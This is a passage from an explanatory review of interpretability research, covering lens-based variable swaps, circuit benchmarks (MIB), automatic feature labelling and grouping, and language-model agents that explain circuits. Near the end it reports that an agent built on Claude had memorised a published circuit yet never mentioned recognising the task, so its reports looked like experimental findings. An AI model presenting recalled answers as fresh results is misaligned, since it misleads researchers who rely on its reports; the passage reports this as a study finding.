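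Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the State step in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers. They used a lens, which is a method for decoding an activation into the words it makes more likely. Their preferred lens for this purpose, the J-lens, estimates how a small change at one layer typically affects the output, averaged over many texts. This gives a direction $\hat{d}_w$ in the residual stream for each word $w$ at each layer. To replace an old word $o$ with a new word $n$, they measured how far the activation $h$ extends along the old word's direction, $p = \hat{d}_o^{\top} h$, and then changed the activation to

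$$h + s\,|p|\,\hat{d}_n - p\,\hat{d}_o$$

The last term removes the part of the activation that lies along the old word, and the middle term adds $s$ times as much along the new one ($s$ is a strength, not the table of states). On the Dallas prompt, replacing "Texas" with "California" at the city's token in layer 21 changed the answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). On questions about the capital of a city's state or country, such swaps could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases.

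This is better evidence for a State variable than a single graph would be, because the same operation works for many values. It also shows why a readable node may not be the variable. "Texas" was also readable at the end of the prompt, just before the model produced "Austin", but Zahedi and colleagues found that the model did not use the state there. Labelling both places "Texas" would correctly describe what they decode to, but would wrongly suggest that the model uses the state in both.

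The lens automates part of the work by supplying a direction for each value, so researchers don't have to trace a prompt for each state. But the researchers still decided that the variable was the state, and they knew which capital each swap should produce. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly and whose words were single tokens, so the result covers a narrower range of inputs.

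The lens directions don't work for every kind of value. When Zahedi and colleagues used them to swap words in prompts asking for antonyms or French translations, the swap succeeded in at most 7% of cases. Copying the whole activation from a prompt containing the new word succeeded in 80% to 88%, so the activation held the information but the lens direction didn't capture it. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over texts preserves names, which mean much the same everywhere, but blurs words with many senses.

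### Many circuits for one computation

If circuits supplied their own causal variables, one might expect different circuits to perform different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again. The model has to continue with the target, and this rule is the same whatever the words are.

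The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training text. They then drew all the words in a prompt from one band, or from a control mixture of the bands. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. They also started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others.

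| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from different bands differ only slightly more than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, even two runs on the same band share less than 40% of their edges. Edges that look specific to rare or common words help almost as much on the other bands. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover about 99% of the accuracy missing from the common core.

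Interchange interventions gave the most direct evidence that the computation is the same across bands. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. A suitable causal variable would be "the word to copy", with one rule for all words. Naming each circuit separately might have led to one proposed mechanism for rare words and another for common ones.

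One result fits less well. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

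They also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when two exist. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Disabling components confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. Circuits found in repeated runs for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Adding the components specific to one rule did not help with the other.

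Which parts seem to carry a computation also depends on whether a circuit is defined by its edges or its components. ACDC selects individual edges, but many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Evaluating the common core this way raised its accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. A core that mostly fails with only its own edges therefore looks nearly complete when judged by its components.

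These findings come from one family of models and two simple tasks. The circuits also pool all token positions, so the tests could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions.

### How MIB scores circuits

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has separate tracks for finding circuits and finding causal variables. Both tracks use indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The variable track also uses RAVEL, a benchmark about attributes of cities and other entities. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The organisers fix the contrast inputs in advance and keep a private test set.

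In the circuit track, entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or a score for every edge from which the organisers can build them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two metrics are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model. If faithfulness is 0.8 for every circuit smaller than half the network and 1 for every larger one, CPR is 0.9 and CMD is 0.1. If the smaller circuits overshoot at 1.2, CPR rises to 1.1 but CMD stays at 0.1. The overshooting circuits are therefore better only if the aim is performance rather than explanation.

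Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve the indirect object task with a circuit they knew in advance. On this model, they scored how well each method separates the circuit's edges from the other edges, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen (CMD) | Colour questions, Qwen (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
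| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes, no interventions | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

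EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all tasks and both metrics. Patching every edge was unreliable, although it measures the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for patching because it is slow, and that the effects of changing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

Later entries improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes eight methods submitted by three teams. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask, which gave a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on the indirect object task, up from 1.85 for EAP-IG on blended inputs. Another discarded edges whose effect was positive on some samples and negative on others, and generally did well on CMD. The organisers found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.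 Arora and colleagues have since reported that RelP is the best attribution method on the benchmark.

### How MIB scores causal variables

In the variable track, the organisers' causal models supply everything that State needed except its location in the network. Besides the models with an answer position and a carry, there is one for cities, with separate variables for country, continent and language. The question determines which of the three this causal model outputs.

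Going from a circuit to a causal model took considerable work for the indirect object task. The task's circuit was already among the best studied, and Wang and colleagues had found that its S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and its position. Mueller and colleagues repeated those experiments on their own data, defined one variable for the name and one for the position, and fitted a linear rule that predicts the logit difference from the two. They then gave the methods under test these variables and the four heads to search.

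The methods differ in the features they use. DAS learns its directions from the causal model. The other three start from features found without a causal model: the plain coordinates of the activation vector (called neurons in the benchmark), the principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most), or the features of publicly available SAEs. A mask trained using the causal model then selects which of these features to swap. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues also swapped the whole vector. The table gives the IIA at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

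| Features swapped | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Carry | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 91% | 84% | 65% | 64% |
| Plain coordinates | 73% | 82% | 58% | 59% |
| Principal components | 74% | 83% | 56% | 54% |
| SAE features | 65% | 67% | 55% | 57% |
| Whole vector | 68% | 72% | 45% | 53% |

DAS's lead is not surprising, because it was the only method that could shape its features to fit the hypothesis. The comparison between SAE features and plain coordinates is fairer, because the same kind of mask selects from both. SAE features were generally no better than the coordinates, which nobody trained to be interpretable, and were clearly worse on multiple-choice questions. This counts against the idea that SAE features already correspond to causal variables, at least for these variables and these SAEs.

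In the shared task, one team extended DAS with two kinds of nonlinear feature. On Llama, both raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to almost 80%, and for its language from 70% to 79%. The organisers warn that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. The team also tried the simpler kind on the carry, where it scored 65%, the same as DAS. This slightly weakens the idea that Llama represents the carry in a nonlinear form. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable.

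### Is the graph already an explanation?

Some researchers think a circuit can be useful without becoming a small symbolic model. Arora and colleagues argue that circuits may help people oversee a model by revealing reasoning steps that don't appear in its output, and that circuits also offer a way to steer its behaviour, neither of which requires a table of fifty states. Ameisen and colleagues likewise present attribution graphs as descriptions of a model's computation on particular prompts, which is narrower than the claim expressed by a causal model.

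A small causal model can also omit part of the network's computation. The model City → State → Capital has no direct arrow from City to Capital, but Haiku's graph includes a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Adding the arrow would require specifying the value of Capital when City is Dallas and State is California, because the two routes then disagree. The graph shows both routes without specifying that value. Mueller and colleagues also note that a neural network's concepts may differ from those people use for the same task. If they do, insisting on familiar variables could make an explanation worse.

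The graph is arguably the better explanation of why Haiku answered "Austin" to one prompt, but it is much weaker on prompts that nobody has traced. The three-variable model predicts Haiku's answer for any city after any swap of states, so it can be wrong in many more ways. The graphs also depend on some of the same judgements, since people selected and grouped the units in both versions of the Dallas diagram.

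A graph alone also can't show whether a different-looking graph describes the same computation. In the copying task, establishing this took transfer tests and swaps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied only circuits of heads and MLP layers, and leaves open whether circuits made of features have the same problem.

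## Can features be grouped and named automatically?

Turning a pruned attribution graph into a readable diagram requires describing what each feature responds to and deciding which features belong together. Language models have written such descriptions since 2023, while automatic grouping mostly dates from 2026.

### One label per feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages of text alongside the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short label. Then, given only the label and some text, it predicted the activation on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Predictions of 0, 10, 0 and 8 for actual activations of 0, 5, 0 and 4 would score a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale.

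OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The labels also described only what activates a neuron, not how it affects later layers. A neuron that is active on full stops would get the same label whether it prepares the model to capitalise the next word or counts sentences.

Labelling has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost \$1,300 with Llama 3.1 or \$8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about \$200,000 using earlier methods.

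Even the best of the original labels were unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8 (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its label, and only half of the phrases that activated it fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these labels, those with higher scores were not more accurate (correlation −0.1).

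The scores were too high because GPT-4 predicted activations on only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if a passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random passages will.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers as their labels suggested. For a neuron labelled "years", they could copy its activation from another prompt into "The year after 2023 is" and check whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no such effect, possibly because a single neuron is too small a unit to represent a concept. The result therefore does not rule out useful labels for groups of features.

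A high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They scored labels with fuzzing, a test that takes less compute, in which a language model is given a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

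A random network still represents each word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word and a language model can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies mostly still responded to one or a few.

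### Grouping by responses to test prompts

Grouping features requires evidence about what they do on a particular prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) get this evidence by measuring how the features activate on related prompts, called probes. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

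The method records where each feature is most active on each probe. Fixed rules then assign the feature to the first of these roles that it fits:

| Role | Main rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for one word | most active on the same word in at least 80% of probes, and on no other word | Texas |
| Promoter of a coming word | most active on function words such as "is", from layer 7 onwards | Say (Austin) |
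| Relationship | activity spread widely across the prompt | (capital) related |
| Broader concept | most other features that respond to content words | Texas |

A feature's name comes from the content word on which it is most active. A promoter's name instead comes from the nearest suitable content word within seven tokens. Features with the same role and name form a group.

The probes can correct an interpretation based on a single prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is most active on "is", which suggests that it detects that word. On the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and it is most active on the "the" before "capital city", so the method names it "Say (capital)".

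For a graph of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". Processing a graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU.

### Swapping the groups

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by using them to change Gemma's answer to a question about Fort Wayne. They suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified the corresponding groups from a Minnesota graph, and the answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. Many attribution-graph experiments hold attention patterns fixed, but Birardi and Paulo let them change, so the effect had to persist through more of the model's normal computation.

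Each task has groups for the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). The table gives the share of swaps that produced the intended answer.

| Task | Swaps | All three kinds | Best fixed combination | Best settings for each swap | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 31.5% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
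| Author of a character's book | 90 | 5.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features at each layer as the labelled groups. The sets of most influential features had the same total influence as those groups, according to the attribution graph. (For paintings, this comparison covers only 56 swaps.)

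Birardi and Paulo's headline result for states is 72.8%, but for each swap they tried seven combinations of groups at many strengths and kept whichever worked best. Both comparison methods could also vary the strength, but neither could choose among the seven combinations. The result for the best fixed combination is therefore a fairer comparison. That combination still beats both methods easily on the first three tasks, but on paintings it beats only the random features.

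Including the input group usually lowered the success rate. On the book task, amplifying the book and author groups succeeded in 66.7% of swaps, but adding the character group reduced this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that input features encode what the model reads, while the other two kinds encode what it should produce.

They could compare their groups with a person's only for the Dallas graph. They took questions about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states, the human groups for 38, and the human groups with shuffled names for none. The human groups amplified far fewer features, four on average compared with 97. All these experiments used the automatic method's groups for the state being replaced, so the comparison covers only half of each swap.

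The failures show that a plausible name can be wrong. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Windows with Oculus in a question about a company's founder, Gemma started to name the Oculus Rift, a product, instead of the founder, Palmer Luckey. The feature groups they thought represented the company apparently represented its products. Similarly, the features grouped under Kansas led Gemma to name Hutchinson, another city in the state, instead of its capital, Topeka.

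Removing the original answer is weaker evidence than producing the intended one. On the state task, swaps using the labelled groups removed the original answer 93% of the time, and swaps using random features removed it 83% of the time. On the other three tasks, random features removed it more often than the labelled groups did.

### The same feature under two names

A feature's name can also depend on which prompt a researcher traces. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland and found that the same 15 features were called "Say (Austin)" in the first and "Say (Sacramento)" in the second. Another four were called "Texas" in the first and "California" in the second.

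Birardi and Paulo regard these changes as appropriate because each name fits its own prompt. But if the same feature is active for both states, it can't by itself distinguish between them. It may represent something more general, such as "a state" or "say a state capital". The researchers, rather than the method, established that Texas and California are values of the same variable when they specified that each question has a city, a state and a capital. They don't claim that the method can fully identify a model's hidden variables.

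The method also depends on hand-written rules. The researchers adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot graphs before fixing them, and when they later clustered the features without the rules, about ten types fit the data better than four. On a French prompt, the groups made no sense until the researchers added a list of French function words.

### Grouping by inputs and outputs

*ADAG* describes a system that groups features by which words in the prompt activate them and which answers they promote. It comes from the team that traced the Dallas circuit in Llama's neurons, and it uses those neurons as its features.

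The team argues that the usual evidence, the text around a feature's most active token and the words the feature directly promotes, is too local. After the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding eight tokens alone do not explain a neuron's activation well. Many neurons in early layers also have their largest effects on later tokens.

ADAG therefore computes two profiles for each feature on each prompt. If $f$ is the feature's activation, $x_i$ the vector for the prompt's $i$-th token and $y_j$ the logit of the $j$-th candidate answer, the profiles are

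$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = f\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f}$$

The input attribution estimates how much each token contributes to the feature, and the output contribution estimates how much the feature contributes to each answer. On the Dallas prompt, a "Texas" feature should have a large input attribution for "Dallas" and a large output contribution for "Austin".

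To compare two features on prompt $c$, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles, $a_c$, and of their output profiles, $b_c$, and replaces negative values with zero. It then averages the harmonic mean of the two over the set $C$ of prompts where both features appear in the graph:

$$S = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. If two features respond to the same words ($a_c = 0.9$) but have different effects on the answer ($b_c = 0.1$), the ordinary average of the two similarities is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one feature promotes the answers that the other suppresses, $b_c$ is zero and so is the harmonic mean.

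The next step, spectral clustering, treats the features as a network in which similar features have strong links. With $S$ now standing for the table of all pairwise similarities, and $D$ for a diagonal matrix of each feature's total similarity to the others, ADAG computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

It takes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues and uses them as coordinates that place strongly linked features close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the features into $k$ groups.

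If the features formed exactly three groups, each internally connected and with no similarity between groups, $L$ would have exactly three eigenvalues equal to zero. Real features overlap, so the right number of groups, $k$, is less obvious, and a person chooses it. The team used 64 groups for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition. With 64 groups, the silhouette score, which measures how well separated groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.19. However, almost none of the groups mixed features with opposite effects, and simpler clustering methods produced such mixed groups much more often.

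### Naming and testing ADAG's groups

ADAG uses a language model to write two descriptions of each group from the group's average profile, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. To score each description, another run predicts the profile from only the description and the prompts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles.

The team compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas circuit. For inputs, the average score was 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert. For outputs, it was 0.812 for the language model and 0.648 for the expert.

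The comparison favours the language model, because ADAG generated 20 descriptions per group and kept the highest-scoring one. For outputs, the same language model wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so it may also have predicted better from its own wording. People had already formed the groups, so these scores do not measure the quality of ADAG's clustering.

The team tested its automatic groups by switching them off. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. With the group "capital city first token" off, its top answer was "Texas", at 93.4%. With "Dallas Texas" off, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off "not[southern capitals]", a group that suppresses southern capitals as answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Switching off most other groups had little effect, so these changes were not just due to disrupting the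 network. On a single prompt about medication, changing the strength of certain groups also changed how often Llama gave harmful advice.

The name "Dallas Texas" suggests a problem for causal models, because a group that contains both the city and the state can't be used to change one while leaving the other alone. The hand-made diagram has separate groups for Dallas and Texas, but features for both steps respond to the word "Dallas" and promote the answer "Austin". ADAG's profiles record only these two ends of the computation, so they can look almost the same for consecutive steps.

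A clear name can also make a poor description harder to notice. ADAG uses another language model to turn each pair of descriptions into a short name. For example, the input description behind the name "Iowa geography" mentions "Rapids" in relation to New York City.

### Asking a language model to form the groups

Patel and colleagues took a simpler approach and gave the whole job to a language model, GPT-5 mini. It first describes each feature in the graph, using five passages that activate it and lists of the tokens it promotes and suppresses. It then forms the groups in three stages:

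1. It reads descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and may leave a feature ungrouped or, rarely, start a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features and removing irrelevant groups.

The instructions contain much of what a human annotator would know. For example, they tell the model to separate features for "Texas" from features that promote the word "Texas", and to ignore features that respond only to grammar. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one with about 585 costs about 60 cents.

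Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and picked which of ten features belonged to that group. In the other, it picked which five of ten passages had activated the group's features.

| Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the passages | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
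| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |

The automatic groups did much better on the first test, but that test favored them in two ways. First, it represented each feature by a description written by a language model, and the automatic method had used the same descriptions to form its groups. Second, the wrong options were features that the annotator had left ungrouped. When the automatic method had considered every feature, these were ones it had judged irrelevant, so they were probably easier to rule out. On the second test, which used actual passages, the human and automatic groups did about equally well.

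The method also did well at finding intermediate steps. Patel and colleagues traced 100 questions about capitals, half involving a US state and half involving another country. The method produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained relevant features that the method missed, and in the third, the graph contained none. Suppressing the state and country groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation raised it.

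This is good evidence that a language model can find a hidden step without being told what it is. However, the method annotated each question separately, so it produced only single values such as "Texas", "Vermont" and "Germany". The researchers also knew what the hidden step should be and searched the group names for it.

When Patel and colleagues ran the same method on Gemma's ordinary neurons, it grouped only 22% of them, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

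### Searching for unexpected mechanisms

Cheap annotation lets researchers trace prompts without knowing in advance what to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished Wikipedia passages. They had GPT-5.4 rate each graph on criteria such as hidden intermediate steps and unexpected mechanisms, then used the ratings to choose ten for manual review. They considered two of the ten interesting.

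In one example, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the model generated more text, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so the researchers suggest that it was planning ahead. But "fork" here already means a branch of a river, so the features may just reflect the meaning of the next word. The researchers did not report an experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

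In the other, the model had to name an Academy Award category, and the graph had a separate group for each of several likely answers. Both graphs offer hypotheses for a person to test. The researchers reviewed only ten graphs, so they can't tell from this search how many interesting ones the ratings missed.

### Good scores for uninformative groups

Patel and colleagues found a case where labels fit their groups well but reveal little about the computation. They annotated graphs for about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, so useful groups might have names like "sum ends in 5" or "sum near 90".

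The method produced groups such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "digits and currency". A language model classified the names of all 1,885 groups and found that only 12 described an arithmetic mechanism, while 1,228 referred to surface tokens and 542 to producing a number. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on finding the feature and 70% on finding the passages, both well above chance.

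Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. A group for the digit 4 can be perfectly coherent and accurately labeled without showing how the model combines that 4 with an 8 to get a sum ending in 2. A causal model needs a variable for that result and a rule for computing it. The scores would also stay the same if the group had no effect on the answer.

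The groups may be missing because Gemma adds differently from Haiku and does not have them. Another likely cause is that the descriptions behind the labels came from ordinary text, where a feature that tracks sums may appear to respond to dates or prices.

ADAG's profiles came from the addition problems themselves, and its groups were more informative. The team traced Llama on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One group, "sums near 42", was mainly active when the total was around 40 or 140, and another was active when the total was even.

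Experiments gave these names only partial support. For 18 + 24, the team switched off each group in the circuit and, in separate tests, doubled its strength, and Llama's top answer was always 42. Switching off one of the groups for even sums gave 41 and 43 probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%, as expected if the group helps keep the answer even. But when the team switched off the "sums near 42" group, 42 still had a probability of 93.8%.

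Llama may have several groups of features that can do the same job, or the groups may not match the steps it takes. Changing one group at a time can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would use the proposed steps to predict a specific wrong answer, then try to produce it by changing several groups together. None of the three grouping methods includes a way to design such follow-up experiments, although Birardi and Paulo suggest using an agent that chooses each new probe based on the results of the last.

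## Can language-model agents work out what circuit components do?

An agent is a language model that can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Unlike the methods for grouping features, it can design its own follow-up experiments. In principle, it could therefore explain a circuit the way researchers do by hand, by observing a component, proposing what it does, intervening to test the proposal, and revising it if the test fails.

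### Agents for single neurons and features

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which runs this loop on neurons in vision models. It extends a 2023 agent that could only probe other systems with text. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that reads both text and images. The agent writes a short program, runs it, reads the output and writes the next one. Its tools can find the 15 images in a standard dataset that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a description, and edit images. For example, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties to check whether a neuron responds to the bow tie in both.

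To score a neuron's label, the researchers generated images that should activate the neuron if the label was right, along with unrelated images, and measured how the neuron responded. They did this for 100 neurons in each of three models. MAIA's labels predicted the responses better than labels written in a single pass, and often as well as labels from human experts who used the same tools. MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images.

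*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a similar system for single features in language models. One part searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text. Another part explains a feature by writing 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not, scoring the explanation on seven metrics, and revising it to improve the weakest scores. Revision changed the single-pass label of one feature from expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting to informal French in that context.

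A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence that revision helps than they seem, because each original label competed against up to four revised ones. With four revised labels, all as good as the original, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent had also revised its labels to improve the metrics later used to rank them.

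### Explaining six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could explain whole circuits. They collected six circuits that researchers had already explained by hand:

| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Completing a year with a later one | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
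| Three-letter acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colour of a named object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Contents of a named box | Llama-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, gets 20 prompts for the task and one component to explain. It can look up token positions, see which tokens a head attends to, patch activations from another prompt, and use the logit lens, which decodes a component's output into the words it makes more likely. In each round it analyses the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. Its instructions require some patching, so it can't rely on observation alone. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions, without further experiments.

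One of the components was head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, a "name mover" in the indirect object circuit. The agent found that this head attends mostly to the person who is not giving anything. It proposed five explanations, including that the head attends to recipients after verbs of giving, and that it attends to names near the start of the sentence. To distinguish them, the agent tried sentences with other verbs (such as "Sarah talked to"), reversed the order of the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head attends to the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name.

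That is close to the published explanation. But the agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than a name's identity, because patching had not transferred specific names. That conclusion fits poorly with the original finding that the head's weights copy whatever name it attends to. So a description can match a component's published role and still get part of the mechanism wrong.

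Haklay and colleagues scored the descriptions by having GPT-5 match each one to a group in the published explanation. They compared the agent with a single-pass baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and described the component without running its own experiments. Both did fairly well, though usually not perfectly, and the agent had no consistent advantage.

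The matching test is rather easy because GPT-5 only has to choose among two to seven descriptions. In the task with years, one group contains all the heads and the other contains all the MLP layers, so a description that only gives the component type could be enough to match it correctly.

### Problems with published answers

Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing an agent's explanations with published ones can mislead even when the scores look good, partly because the published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. The agent did not consistently find the expected pattern in the Pythia "previous-token head". That label fits only 42% of cases in general text, though it may still be right for the indirect object task. In the circuit for tracking the contents of a box, 40 heads are labelled as fetching the right object, but some of them did not behave that way on 500 examples of the task,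 so an agent that described those heads accurately would score lower.

Scoring only the final description also leaves out how the agent reached it. The agent tests its hypotheses on new prompts, while the single-pass baseline can't revise its descriptions. Haklay and colleagues consider this a key advantage of the agent. Such testing is a reason to trust an individual description more, but on these tasks the agent's descriptions did not match the experts' more often than the baseline's did.

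The most serious problem is that Claude had memorised one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the indirect object circuit without tools, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly used different terms from the original study, so anyone reading its reports would have had little reason to suspect memorisation. For the circuit about boxes, Claude said it did not know the published result, but it could still guess a broadly similar mechanism from the task's name and one example.

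### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the indirect object task. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

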